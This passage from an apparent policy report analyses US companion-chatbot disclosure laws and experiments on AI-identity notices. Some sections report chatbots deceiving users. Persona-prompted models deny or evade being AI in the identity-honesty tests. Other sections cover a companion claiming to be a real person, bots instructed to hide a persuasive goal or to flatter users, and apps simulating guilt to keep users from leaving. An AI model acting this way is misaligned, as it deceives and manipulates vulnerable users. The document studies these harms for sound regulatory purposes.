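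When a provider knows that a user is a minor, it must tell them they are dealing with AI, whether or not anyone would be misled. By default, it must also remind the minor at least every three hours to take a break and that they are not talking to a human. Users of any age must be able to see a statement that companion chatbots "may not be suitable for some minors", which gives only one limitation and describes it vaguely.

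Unlike New York, California lets users sue. A person injured by a violation can seek an injunction, legal fees, and the greater of actual damages and $1,000 per violation. Because the violation must have caused the injury, someone who always knew that her companion was a program would struggle to show that a missing identity notice harmed her.

### Other triggers in Maine, Utah and Washington

Maine applies a test like California's to ordinary commerce. The Maine Legislature's *Required disclosure of use of artificial intelligence chatbot to engage in trade* (2025) requires a business to notify consumers if its chatbot "may mislead or deceive a reasonable consumer" into thinking it is human. In Maine, the mattress shop would have to disclose that Kate is a chatbot even if it meant no harm and everything Kate told customers was true. A violation counts as an unfair trade practice. The law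 does not specify when or how often the notice must appear (later briefing on Mondaq).

The Utah Legislature's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) usually requires a business to disclose its use of AI in a consumer transaction only if the customer makes a "clear and unambiguous request". It is debatable whether "Are you real?" would qualify. Under this rule, people who never think to ask get no notice, though they may need it most.

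Utah has a stricter rule for licensed occupations. A professional who has a client deal with AI on a sensitive matter, such as medical or financial advice, must disclose this at the start without being asked. The state can impose fines of up to $2,500 per violation, but it cannot enforce these disclosure rules against a business whose AI identifies itself at the outset and throughout the conversation. A company accused of breaking Utah's consumer protection statutes also cannot defend itself by arguing that the AI made the statement, which matters for the dispute over "I missed you".

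The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026), which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires providers of companion chatbots to give every user a notice that the chatbot is not human. The notice must appear at the beginning of an interaction and at least every three hours, or every hour for minors. Providers must also take "reasonable measures" to stop the chatbot from "claiming to be human, including when asked", or otherwise contradicting the notice. A provider that takes these measures does not break the law if its chatbot still makes the claim once, although people often describe the rule as a ban. This standard suits chatbots because their makers do not write the individual replies.

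A chatbot that says "I missed you" in Washington probably does not contradict the notice that it is not human, since animals such as dogs also show affection. For minors, however, the law also requires providers to take reasonable measures against chatbots that simulate loneliness, guilt or abandonment when the user tries to leave, a tactic much like one De Freitas and his colleagues found in companion apps. California has no comparably robust rule, as Morgan Lewis (2026) notes. Oregon's law, quoted by Mayer Brown (2026), goes further in one respect. A chatbot there may not tell a minor that it is "sentient or human", or simulate emotional dependence on the user, which might include saying "I missed you". Like New York's ban on humanlike chatbot features for minors, these rules prohibit particular features.

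### Two users, one day

Following two people through the same day is one way to compare the timing rules. Ana talks to her companion chatbot from 7 p.m. to 11.15 p.m. without a break, having not used it earlier. Ben talks to his in six separate ten-minute sessions between breakfast and bedtime.

| Rule | What Ana must see | What Ben must see |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New York, any age | Two notices, at 7 p.m. and by 10 p.m. | One notice, at the start of his first session |
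| California, adult, app plainly presented as AI | No notice | No notice |
| California, adult, app that could pass for a human | A notice, at no set time | A notice, at no set time |
| California, known minor | A disclosure at no set time, and a reminder by 10 p.m. | A disclosure at no set time |
| Washington from 2027, adult | Two notices, at 7 p.m. and by 10 p.m. | Six notices, one per session |
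| Washington from 2027, minor | Five notices, at 7 p.m. and then hourly | Six notices, one per session |

In New York, Ben's other five sessions need no notice because the opening notice is due only once a day and none of his sessions lasts three hours. The summaries by Manatt and Morrison Foerster both leave out the daily limit. A provider that followed either one would show Ben six notices, when the law requires only one.

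The table also depends on what counts as one interaction, which New York's definitions leave unclear. If Ana stops for twenty minutes at 9 p.m. to eat dinner, her provider could treat the rest of the evening as a new interaction. It would then not have to remind her until she had chatted for another three hours, and the once-a-day limit would excuse it from repeating the opening notice. She could therefore get only one notice all evening.

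New York's schedule therefore produces more notices for long sittings than for frequent visits. Ben, who consults his companion six times a day, may rely on it more than Ana, who spends one long evening with hers, but he gets half as many notices. Washington's schedule gives more weight to frequent visits, but it shows Ben the same sentence every time he opens the app.

### Twelve state laws and a disputed date

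Twelve states had passed companion chatbot laws by 1 September 2026, according to *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force. The other nine, in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington, take effect in 2027. All twelve require providers to tell users they are communicating with AI, some only at the start and others repeatedly.

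Five of these states (Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska) do not separate companions from other chatbots in their definitions. Their laws cover any bot that simulates human conversation, with exceptions for business uses and other narrow functions. This approach comes closer to how people use chatbots than New York's three-part test does.

Other counts are higher because they include other kinds of law. JCOTS found that 16 states had passed chatbot legislation in 2026 by the end of July. Tobey and his co-authors identify at least eight further laws that deal only with mental health chatbots, including Illinois's law reserving therapy for licensed professionals. The twelve also exclude Maine's and Utah's general notice rules. Many more proposals are pending or have failed. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) lists nearly 126 chatbot bills introduced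 in 37 states during the year.

Lawyers disagree about when Connecticut's rules begin. The briefing on Mondaq gives 1 October 2026, while DLA Piper (2026) and National Law Review give 1 January 2027 for the companion provisions. The later date is better supported. Connecticut's act covers several subjects, and its provisions take effect on 1 October 2026 "unless otherwise specified", as Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) explain. The Mondaq briefing probably applies that general date to the companion provisions, which have their own. Connecticut requires the notice when users could reasonably mistake the companion for a human, according to Hunton, and a provider can comply with a disclosure that stays visible.

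### Congress and the White House

The main federal proposal, the GUARD Act, would require notices and also bar minors from using companion chatbots, with age checks and criminal penalties. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced it in autumn 2025. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it 22 to 0 on 30 April 2026, as Newsmax's *Senate Panel Advances Bill on AI Chatbots for Kids* (2026) reported, but the Senate had not scheduled a vote by then.

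Before approving the bill, the committee weakened its identity notice. The earlier draft required a chatbot to remind users every 30 minutes that it was not human. The amended bill requires a disclosure only at the start of each conversation, so Ana would see one notice during her evening and Ben would see six. The committee kept a separate recurring statement that the chatbot does not provide medical, legal, financial or psychological services. This statement is closer to a limits list than to an identity notice, and it gives users information they could act on.

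Congress has also considered chatbots in wider bills on children's safety. A House committee approved a package that included the SAFE Bots Act, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. In August 2026 a Senate committee advanced four bills, some of them about chatbots. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that they conflict with a package the House had already passed, which several senators called "toothless". *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act* (Hagen, 2026) explains that the two chambers still had to settle their differences.

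President Trump has tried to discourage states from regulating AI. His executive order authorises federal agencies to issue guidance on whether federal law overrides state AI laws, according to another Mondaq briefing. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the notice laws remain in force unless Congress or a court overrides them. JCOTS reports that the order exempts "child safety protections", and that several states therefore concentrated on minors. The exemption protects Oregon's and Washington's rules for minors more than it protects a notice for adults, such as New York's.

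### For and against the notices, judged by their text

An identity notice costs very little because a company can write one sentence and show it on a timer, without knowing what its model will generate. It also leaves adults free to choose. A user who enjoys an affectionate companion can keep it unchanged except for one extra line on the screen.

A notice rule becomes harder to enforce as legislatures limit it more carefully to people who need the notice. In New York and Washington, an investigator can easily check for the notice by opening the app and waiting three hours. In California and Maine, the investigator must also show that a reasonable person would have been misled, and the 2019 bot law requires proof of what the company intended.

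No regulator appears to have brought a case under any of these notice laws. JD Supra's *New York Laws "RAISE" the Bar in Addressing AI Safety* reports that Kentucky's attorney general has sued a companion chatbot company, but Kentucky is not one of the twelve states. The eight states that sued OpenAI in October 2026 relied on their general consumer protection laws. Three of them, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska, have companion chatbot laws that were not yet in force.

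The notices would be most useful to someone like Mr Wongbandue, whose AI companion reportedly assured him that it was a real person. But in New York, a provider could comply with Section 1702 by displaying the notice at the start, even if the chatbot then told him to ignore it. California's notice has the same weakness for adults. Washington's rule against claiming to be human addresses his case more directly, because a false assurance during an intimate conversation may persuade him more than a banner at the top.

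Unlike him, most companion users already know that no human is typing, as the woman with the app does. California requires a notice only where people would be misled, so these users may never get one. New York requires providers to remind them every day. Neither state requires providers to disclose that the chatbot's affection is a designed effect. Experiments can test whether repeating the notice changes how users feel or behave.

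A provider may also cite the notice as a defence, arguing that a user who read "not human" could not have been deceived about anything else. The California and Utah laws partly address this argument. California's duties add to those under other laws, and Utah's law preserves other legal remedies. A provider that displays the required notice can therefore still face a claim that its chatbot deceived a user by saying "I missed you". The notice would be good evidence that the user knew she was talking to a machine, but weak evidence that she knew the machine had not missed her.

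Legislators could close this gap with the sentence in the Vanel bill, which would be as easy to display and for an investigator to check as the notice New York enacted. But the state would then be taking a position on whether a machine can feel, and a provider might contest that in court. A statement that the company designed the chatbot to express affection would avoid this dispute, since the company knows whether that is true.

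## Experiments on telling people they are talking to a machine

Legislators who require identity notices assume that users who read them will respond, perhaps by trusting the chatbot less or spending less time with it. Researchers test this by giving randomly chosen groups the same message or conversation under different labels, so any difference between the groups comes from the label. Most of these experiments last minutes and use paid volunteers, while the companion laws cover relationships that can last for months.

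### Early experiments, when the notice was news

In 2019 Xueming Luo and colleagues published a field experiment on sales calls. A financial services company phoned more than 6,200 customers, using either human staff or a voice chatbot. When the chatbot did not say it was a machine, it sold as much as proficient staff and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When it said so at the start of the call, the purchase rate fell by almost 80%. Customers who were told were curt with the chatbot and thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic.

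Also in 2019, Fatimah Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues had people play a repeated game in which each player can gain by exploiting the other, but both do better if they cooperate. When the researchers introduced bots as human, players cooperated with them more than with real human partners. This advantage disappeared when players knew they were playing with bots, and their distrust persisted even though the bots kept cooperating.

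In both experiments, the disclosure told people something they did not know. A customer who answered the phone in 2019 had little reason to suspect a machine. The sales result is therefore weaker evidence about companion apps, whose users have chosen to talk to a machine. It also helps explain why legislatures don't leave disclosure to companies, since a company that disclosed voluntarily could lose most of its sales.

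### Persuasion

Later researchers asked whether people discount an argument when they know a machine produced it. Early results conflicted. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which people found arguments credited to AI significantly less persuasive than identical arguments credited to a human, especially a human expert. In another, people who learned that AI had written some advice considered the source less competent, but were just as willing to use the advice. In a third, the label made little difference when the message suited the reader's personality.

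*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on 1,601 Americans. Each participant read a message by OpenAI's GPT-4o in favour of one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some participants that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. On average, support for the policy rose by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. It rose by about one point less under the AI label than under the human label, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The rise differed by only 0.11 points between the AI label and no label. The labels also did not significantly affect how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it.

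These participants noticed and believed the label, as about 95% of those told that AI had written the message thought it had, compared with 31% of those given no label. The label changed their beliefs about the author but not their views on the policy. Older participants were a partial exception, as they responded less well to the AI label than to the human one.

The messages were factual and logical, a style people may find credible whoever wrote it. Gallegos and colleagues expect disclosure to weaken more personal, human-sounding appeals to a greater degree, and these are closer to what a companion chatbot produces. Participants also read only one message and could not reply.

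In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested notices in live conversations. In July 2026, 1,500 British adults gave their view on one of 60 policies and then chatted with a bot for two to six turns. The researchers had instructed the bot to argue for the policy with facts and evidence and to hide that goal. One group saw no notice. Another saw a card before the chat and a permanent banner during it, both with an "AI-generated" label. The remaining participants saw the same label, but their card also quoted the bot's instructions, including the policy it would promote and the order to hide its goal.

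Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points without a notice and by 13.1 points with the AI label. The researchers had decided in advance to treat any effect of the label smaller than 3.7 points as negligible, and their data ruled out a larger one. The label also did not make the bot seem noticeably colder or more manipulative. Afterwards, 97.8% of participants remembered the label, so few had overlooked it.

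Support rose by only 6.3 points among participants who saw the instructions. These participants also reported more counterarguments, rated the bot about five points colder on a 100-point scale, and favoured stronger penalties for the campaign behind it. They did not become significantly angrier, and they wrote slightly more messages than people who saw no notice. The effect went in the same direction on all 60 policies.

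This is probably the closest any experiment has come to testing a feature disclosure, because the card told people what the bot's makers had designed it to do. But the card revealed a hidden aim, not a feigned feeling. It also revealed the bot's instructions to conceal that aim, which could put people off whatever the aim was, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of revealing the aim from the effect of revealing the concealment. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr add that the disclosure's effect may weaken as people get used to it.

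A companion app could apply the same principle with a notice such as "We designed this chatbot to say it missed you so that you will come back more often." The woman with the app would learn more from this than from a statement that the greeting expresses no real feeling. However, the provider would have to admit its purpose and could misrepresent it, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want such disclosures to be binding and open to audit.

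### Advice about health and quarrels

People may treat advice about their own lives differently from arguments about policy. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* reports two studies that varied who was named as the author. In the first, about 1,050 participants rated advice credited to a human as more empathic and more reliable than advice credited to an AI. The gaps were 0.27 and 0.28 standard deviations, a measure of how widely individual ratings vary. Psychologists usually call a gap of about 0.2 small. Participants rated advice credited to a human and an AI together no higher than advice credited to an AI alone.

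The medical studies measured what people thought of the advice, but someone can think less of advice and still take it. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, looked at both. Sycophantic AI flatters and agrees with users even when they are wrong. The researchers had 2,610 people discuss a quarrel from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified. Everyone talked to the same kind of chatbot for eight turns, and only the banner above the chat differed. The table gives each banner's effect in standard deviations, compared with no banner.

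| Banner above the chat | Moral trust in the chatbot | Likelihood of using it again | Belief that they were in the right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "This chatbot is AI, not human" | No detectable change | No detectable change | -0.05, could be chance |
| It may agree with you even when you are wrong | -0.18 | -0.15 | -0.08, could be chance |
| The same warning, plus its harm to relationships and well-being | -0.16 | -0.11 | -0.09, could be chance |

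The identity notice had no detectable effect on any measure. The two warnings about flattery made people trust the chatbot slightly less, but did not reliably make them less sure that they had been in the right, or more willing to apologise and make amends. Ibrahim and colleagues cannot rule out a small benefit. They had set 0.15 as the smallest effect that would matter, and for the belief in being right, the plausible range for both warnings extended to about 0.2. They asked people whether they should apologise, but did not check whether anyone did.

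Dennett's proposal relies heavily on lists of a chatbot's limits, and such a list would include a warning like this one, that the chatbot may agree with you when you are wrong. This result is a problem for his proposal because a user can lower her opinion of the chatbot and still leave the conversation convinced by it.

It is unclear why the warning did so little when the card in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment halved persuasion. One difference is that the card named the exact position the bot would argue for, whereas a warning that a chatbot "may" flatter lets readers decide that it is correct in their own case. Ibrahim and colleagues similarly suggest that people accept that a bias affects others but doubt that it affects them. They also suggest that flattery works by making people feel understood and cared for, a feeling none of the banners reduced. If that is right, a limits list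 would be least effective in emotional conversations.

### Feeling heard

Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak (2024) compared human and AI replies and varied what people believed about who had written them. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* reports that people in these experiments generally found the AI replies more supportive, but that this advantage disappeared when they believed a reply came from AI. When the researchers labelled all replies truthfully, people felt equally heard by the AI and the human.

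*People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* describes a later experiment in which AI wrote all the replies and the researchers randomly credited some to a human. People rated the replies credited to a human as more empathetic, but less so the more they suspected that the human had used AI to edit them. As the title indicates, people tend to choose empathy from a human when they have the choice, even though they rate AI empathy higher.

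An identity notice can therefore make a reply less comforting. A lonely user might see that as a loss, while others might say she is better off without comfort that depends on mistaking a machine for a person. Some benefit remains, however. In another experiment described in *Third-party evaluators*, people benefited from talking about their feelings for 25 minutes whether they believed their partner was a human or an AI.

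All three experiments compare people who think they have heard from a machine with people who think they have heard from a person. The woman with the app has never thought a person was typing, so their results can't show how she will react to a daily reminder.

*CompanionSim* (2026), a study of companion-style conversation, comes somewhat closer to her case. In a US sample, it found that when a chatbot described itself as an AI, people liked it less and had less "cognitive trust" in it, which roughly means confidence in its competence. Such statements were not among the behaviours that reduced "affective trust", or emotional trust. "User relationship claims" reduced likeability and both kinds of trust. This might suggest that lines such as "I missed you" put people off, but the study used synthetic data, and someone already attached to a companion may respond quite differently.

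### Repeated reminders to companion users

Laws such as New York's now require companion chatbots to remind users every three hours that they are talking to a machine, but no published trial appears to have tested repeated reminders in such a chatbot. No trial appears to have told users that a particular expression of feeling is a designed effect, either. *A Scoping Review of the Ethical Perspectives on Anthropomorphising Large Language Model-Based Conversational Agents* (2026) notes more generally that researchers mostly propose remedies and measures for anthropomorphism without validating them. A trial would be feasible, because researchers have already run four-week randomised experiments with 1,000 to 2,000 people that varied a chatbot's voice or warmth, and they could vary the notice in the same way.

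In February 2026 Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argued in the journal *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* that mandatory reminders may be useless or even harmful. Theirs is an opinion paper and reports no new experiment. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises the argument, which has three parts:

- **Users already know.** People in relationships with chatbots are aware that their companions are not human, and they form strong attachments anyway.
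- **Reminders may encourage confiding.** People tell chatbots intimate things because they believe that a machine will not judge or tease them. Confiding then deepens the attachment.
- **Reminders may hurt.** Some users are grateful for a chatbot's support and sad that it is not a person. A reminder could make an isolated user feel more alone.

The paper draws partly on the two researchers' work on Replika. Laestadius told Milwaukee's public radio station that they had studied how users described the app and found long friendships and romances with a chatbot that its maker clearly advertises as an AI (Kokal, 2026, *Should chatbots remind you that they're not real?*). According to *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, their analysis of Replika forum posts identified several factors that may encourage dependence, including the app's humanlike appearance and its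 expressions of intense need. Their findings support the claim that users already know they are talking to a machine, and give some support to rules about humanlike features.

*Intimate Strangers by Design* (2026), an interview study of people with AI companions, independently supports the point about confiding. It quotes one participant: "I can tell it anything. It's not going to judge." Another, who is autistic, felt safer sharing some things with AI because other people had judged them for oversharing. These interviews explain why people confide in a chatbot, but nobody has measured whether they confide more after a reminder.

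The first part of the argument also makes the other two harder to defend. If users already know they are talking to a machine, it is unclear why a notice saying so would make them confide more or feel worse. The explanation would have to be that the reminder brings a known fact to mind at a bad moment, much as a widow knows her husband is dead but may not want to hear it every three hours. That is plausible for distress but less so for confiding, since someone who already shares secrets with a machine because it is a machine needs little encouragement.

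Their gravest warning is that telling a vulnerable user that the companion cannot be reached in this reality could prompt the user to attempt suicide. In a final message, one young person who died by suicide had expressed a wish to join the chatbot. This is evidence that such a wish can occur, but it does not show that a reminder caused it. Laestadius also described Replika users who felt suicidal when the chatbot behaved erratically and broke the illusion. A sudden change in a companion's personality is a larger shock than a banner, though the difference might be smaller if the chatbot interrupted an intimate conversation to deliver the notice itself.

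In Higley (2026), *Ask the expert*, Campos-Castillo says New York's notice includes the statement that the companion "is unable to feel human emotion". That statement comes from the Vanel bill, and the enacted law leaves it out. Her objection may well be stronger against the bill's version, because users who know they are talking to an AI may still hope that it cares about them.

Other experts support notices. Kokal notes that an American Psychological Association (APA) panel issued a health advisory encouraging developers to build them in. Researchers quoted in UBC News' *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026) also think that reminders within the chat could help, and say that some users don't know that chatbots are not real. That last claim contradicts the first part of Laestadius and Campos-Castillo's argument, but both could be right about different people. A reminder could help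 a confused user and distress an isolated one, so lawmakers writing one rule for everybody have to weigh the benefit to one group against the harm to the other.

The two sides disagree less about lying. Laestadius told Kokal that a chatbot should never lie to a user about its status and that marketing should never leave it ambiguous. Washington's rule against claiming to be human would meet the first demand without timed reminders. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo don't reject all reminders. They want researchers to find out when reminders should appear and when they should pause, since a message that does little harm in a casual chat could be dangerous during a crisis.

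That research is difficult because the people most at risk are in crisis, and an ethics board is unlikely to let researchers experiment on them. Laestadius points out that the chatbot companies hold the relevant data. She would like them to share it with independent researchers and commit in advance to publishing the findings, whatever they are.

### Whether chatbots admit to being AI

Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026) argue in *Disclosure by Design* that a chatbot should always answer truthfully when a user directly asks whether it is an AI. Companies can easily omit an on-screen notice, and phone calls have no screen to show one, but developers could train the model itself to answer truthfully. Users who enjoy role-play could continue uninterrupted until they wanted to check.

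The researchers, most of them at Britain's AI Security Institute, tested six models in text. They asked each one 20 versions of the question, such as "Are you a human?", under 35 different system prompts (instructions a model receives before the conversation starts). They repeated every combination ten times, for 7,000 tests per model. GPT-4o sorted the answers into clear admissions, evasions and claims to be human, and its labels matched those of human reviewers on 99% of a sample of 200.

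| What the system prompt told the model | How often it clearly admitted to being AI, in text |
| --- | --- |
| To be a helpful assistant | Almost always in most models; much less often in Hume's EVI |
| To be a named person, such as Jane, aged 20 | Less than 50% of the time in most models |
| To be Jane and never break character | Less often still |
| To be Jane and never say it is an AI | Less than 1.5% of the time in every model |

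The prompt that only names a persona may matter most for companion chatbots, because a provider would ordinarily set one up by giving it a name and a character. A model can then deny being a machine without being told to lie. Longer descriptions of the character generally reduced admissions of being a machine further. One model's reply as Sarah included a giggle and the claim to be a "totally normal, completely human friend".

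The researchers counted both evasions and false claims as failures, so an admission rate below 50% does not mean that the model claimed to be human in all the other cases. They also asked only one question per conversation, always in English. Several of the models are now old, and newer ones may do better or worse.

Adding the sentence "Always disclose you are AI when asked" to the start of the prompt did not reliably make models admit they were AI. When the prompt also forbade the model to say it was an AI, the admission rate stayed below 25% and was often zero. The researchers also tested two of the models, GPT-4o and EVI, by voice. The added sentence improved GPT-4o's answers under every kind of prompt in voice, but only under the helpful-assistant prompt in text. It improved EVI's answers in text but had almost no effect in voice.

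Gausen and colleagues suggest stronger measures, such as training models to be honest about their identity whatever the system prompt says. They also suggest a filter that detects when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine and ensures a truthful answer. These results bear on Washington's requirement of "reasonable measures" against false claims to be human. A provider that writes a humanlike persona and adds one line about honesty might find it hard to argue that this was enough. In Utah, where disclosure is usually required only if the customer asks, a company that relies on the model's own answer could break the law without meaning to.

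A model could pass every test without having to say anything about "I missed you". The researchers' rules require an honest answer to "Are you human?" but allow the chatbot to stay in character when a user asks "Are you my girlfriend?", which they treat as a question about a role, or "Do you feel lonely sometimes?", which they treat as only hinting at identity. For the woman with the app, the question about loneliness may matter more, because she already knows the answer to "Are you human?"

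### Belief, feeling and behaviour

Whether notices "work" depends on whether they are supposed to change what people believe, how they feel or what they do.

Few people in an ordinary chat window now need a notice to know that they are talking to an AI. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, 98% to 99% of participants in every group knew that they had talked to one, including those who saw no label. Almost 30% of the people without a label wrongly recalled seeing one. A notice can still inform a caller who hears a convincing voice, or someone as vulnerable as Mr Wongbandue, but such people are rare among paid volunteers in online experiments.

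People can know that something is not human and still feel that it is "a bit sentient", as Laestadius remarked to Kokal. Freire and colleagues describe a related effect, in which fluent and emotional language gives the impression of a mind even to people who know they are using a computer. They call it "linguistic pareidolia", after the tendency to see faces in clouds. The reports of the label experiments described here don't mention asking participants whether they thought the chatbot had feelings, which is the belief that a feature disclosure would try to correct.

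A notice seems to change people's feelings mainly when it tells them something they didn't know. People felt less heard when they learned that a reply came from AI, and they found a bot colder when they read its secret instructions. Their warmth towards the bot stayed about the same when a label told them what they already knew. If that pattern holds, the identity notices in New York and Washington should neither comfort nor distress most companion users, though a few could be severely distressed without it showing in the average.

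Behaviour is the hardest of the three to change, and researchers have measured it least, since most of the experiments record opinions and intentions. Luo's sales calls are the main exception, but those customers did not know they were talking to a machine. For companion users, the relevant behaviour would be how many hours they spend with the chatbot, what secrets they tell it, and whether they stay when it says it is hurt that they are leaving. A provider could measure all of these by randomly assigning users different notices.

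A legislature might still require the notice on the ground that people are entitled to know what they are talking to, even if knowing doesn't change what they do. That justification doesn't depend on evidence about behaviour, but it is a stronger reason to tell users once, or whenever they ask, than to tell them every three hours.

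## New York's ban on humanlike chatbot features for minors

New York has gone beyond requiring notices for users under 18. On 28 October 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul signed bill S9051B, which makes it unlawful to give minors a chatbot that claims feelings or friendship, even if it discloses that it is a machine. The text of the law, the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026), lists twelve "unsafe" features that providers must leave out.

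Reports give different start dates for the ban. The law's text and an Associated Press story carried by Boston 25 News both give 1 January 2027. Engadget's *New York governor signs AI chatbot child safety law* says six months after signing, which would be late April. Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) mentions a news report that gives 1 June, and an approval memorandum that might change the date in the text. The January date is the best supported, and The Legal 500's *New York Enacts AI Chatbot Safeguards For Minors* (2026), a law firm's analysis published three weeks after the signing, still gives it.

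### What the chatbot may not do

Six of the twelve features concern how humanlike the chatbot seems. The examples in the right-hand column are invented.

| What the law forbids | A reply that would probably break the rule |
| --- | --- |
| Suggesting that the chatbot is a real or fictional character who is human, alive or feels human emotions | "I missed you" |
| Stating or implying a personal or professional relationship with the user, or the role of an authority figure | "You're my best friend" |
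| Presenting output as the chatbot's personal opinion, or making emotional appeals | "Please don't go, I'd be so hurt" |
| Flattery or sycophancy | "You're the cleverest person I've ever talked to" |
| Unprompted questions or remarks about the user's emotions | "Are you lonely tonight?", in the middle of an algebra problem |
| Deceiving minors about the system's "mechanical and non-sentient nature" | "Other bots pretend, but I really do feel things" |

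The ban also covers encouraging secrecy or isolation, putting engagement ahead of safety guardrails, promoting self-harm or drug abuse, and producing sexual content. Another clause restricts the chatbot's memory, and the last lets the attorney general ban additional features that simulate companionship or deceive minors.

The deception rule protects children whom the FTC's reasonable-person test might not. It covers output with a "capacity or tendency to deceive" minors, including "credulous and unthinking minors". A provider therefore could not defend a chatbot's claim that "I really do feel things" by showing that most teenagers would not believe it.

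The memory clause also forbids some humanlike features that don't deceive anyone, so the legislature was evidently concerned with intimacy as well as honesty. A chatbot may not use personal matters that the user mentioned more than twelve hours ago or in an earlier session. "I kept wondering how your interview went" would break both this rule and the one on emotions. "I remember that you had an interview" would also break the memory rule, even though the statement is true if the app stored the fact.

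The ban also rules out role-play. If a student preparing for an English exam asks a chatbot to play Juliet and answer questions about her family, the chatbot presents itself as a fictional human. The law makes no exception for users who asked for the role-play and know the chatbot is pretending.

### The age check, the exemptions and the penalties

The ban also covers adults who have not proved their age. A provider may offer the listed features only if it does not know that the user is a minor and has used an approved method to determine that the user is not one. If the woman with the companion app lives in New York and declines the age check, the provider may no longer let her chatbot tell her that it missed her.

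Until the attorney general's rules on age checks take effect, providers must follow a set of temporary requirements:

- They may believe a user who says she is a minor, but not one who merely says she is an adult.
- They must offer more than one way to check age, including one that needs no government identification or keeps the user anonymous to the provider.
- They must use the information for nothing else, and normally delete it immediately after the check.

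The permanent rules will come largely from the SAFE for Kids Act, New York's law on addictive social media feeds. *New York Will Force Unskippable Warnings On Social Media* (Frieth, 2026) reports that the act is due to take effect on 25 January 2027. The temporary requirements may therefore matter for only a few weeks.

A 15-year-old girl could still pass the age check, for example by having her older brother show his face to the camera. The law defines a "covered minor" as someone the provider actually knows to be under 18. The Legal 500 suggests that a provider with a compliant check and no such knowledge may be able to argue that it is not liable. Liability is less clear if the girl then tells the chatbot that she is in ninth grade. A court would have to decide whether the provider "knows" this when its system has received the information but no employee has read the conversation.

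The law covers any generative AI system that converses in ordinary language and adapts to what the user types. This is much broader than New York's 2025 notice law, which covers only systems designed to simulate a relationship. The ban exempts chatbots used solely for customer service, and those used solely for efficiency, research or technical assistance, but only if they cannot respond on other topics. It also exempts a business's internal tools. ChatGPT can discuss almost anything, so OpenAI could not exempt it by marketing it as a research tool. The law has no separate exemption for a school's reading assistant.

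Only the attorney general has an express right to sue. The office can seek damages, the return of profits, the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it, and civil penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. The text does not define what counts as one violation. If a chatbot sent one forbidden message to each of a thousand children, and each message counted as a violation, the maximum penalty would be $25 million, but a court might instead treat the underlying design as one violation.

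### Three replies to a 15-year-old

Few people would object to barring a chatbot from telling a child that it loves her, but a homework helper's ordinary replies are harder to classify.

**"I'm sorry you had a bad day."** If the girl has just typed that her day was awful, the rule against unprompted remarks about emotions does not apply, because the chatbot is responding to what she wrote. The word "sorry" may still be a problem, because taken literally it expresses sympathy, which is a human emotion. But people also use it as a courtesy, and a ticket machine that displays "Sorry, out of order" does not suggest that it feels regret. If she had only asked about algebra and the chatbot inferred her mood from her tone, the remark would be unprompted. If she had described the bad day in yesterday's session, the remark would break the memory rule. "That sounds like a hard day" avoids the problem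 with "sorry", but it could still be unprompted or break the memory rule.

**"I think your essay is good."** "I think" presents the judgement as the chatbot's own opinion. The law forbids such opinions whether "prompted or unprompted", so the ban applies even though the girl asked for one. "The essay has a clear argument" is probably lawful and gives her much the same assessment, so here the rule may change the chatbot's wording more than its influence on her.

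The rule on flattery is also hard to apply because the law does not define the word. Accurate praise is presumably not flattery, but an investigator would have to read an essay to judge whether praise for it was accurate. CCIA's *Veto Request on NY S 9051 A 10379* (2026), an industry letter, quotes narrower wording that would have barred a chatbot from putting flattery ahead of the user's safety. The signed text drops the comparison with safety and forbids flattery outright, so undeserved praise for a dull essay would be unlawful even though it endangers nobody.

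**"I'm always here for you"** is the reply most likely to break the law, because it implies a personal relationship. A provider could argue that it only describes a service that is open all night, but "You can use this app at any time" would convey that without sounding like a friend. If the chatbot said "I'm always here for you" as the girl was trying to leave, it might also be an emotional appeal.

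The same sentence would be hardest to give up in an emergency. Babel and colleagues would allow such a claim to prevent a suicide, but New York's law has no exception for a crisis. The chatbot could still urge the girl to call a crisis line.

All three replies are also open to doubt because the law forbids "design features" that generate the listed outputs, and providers do not write individual replies. A provider might argue that one stray "I'm always here for you" is an accident of the model rather than a feature. The attorney general could answer that the law applies if the feature generates such output "at any point" in an interaction. Washington's law avoids much of this dispute by requiring "reasonable measures" against forbidden claims. New York's law has no such standard, so a provider that trained its model carefully cannot be sure that its effort would count.

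### The case for the ban and the case against it

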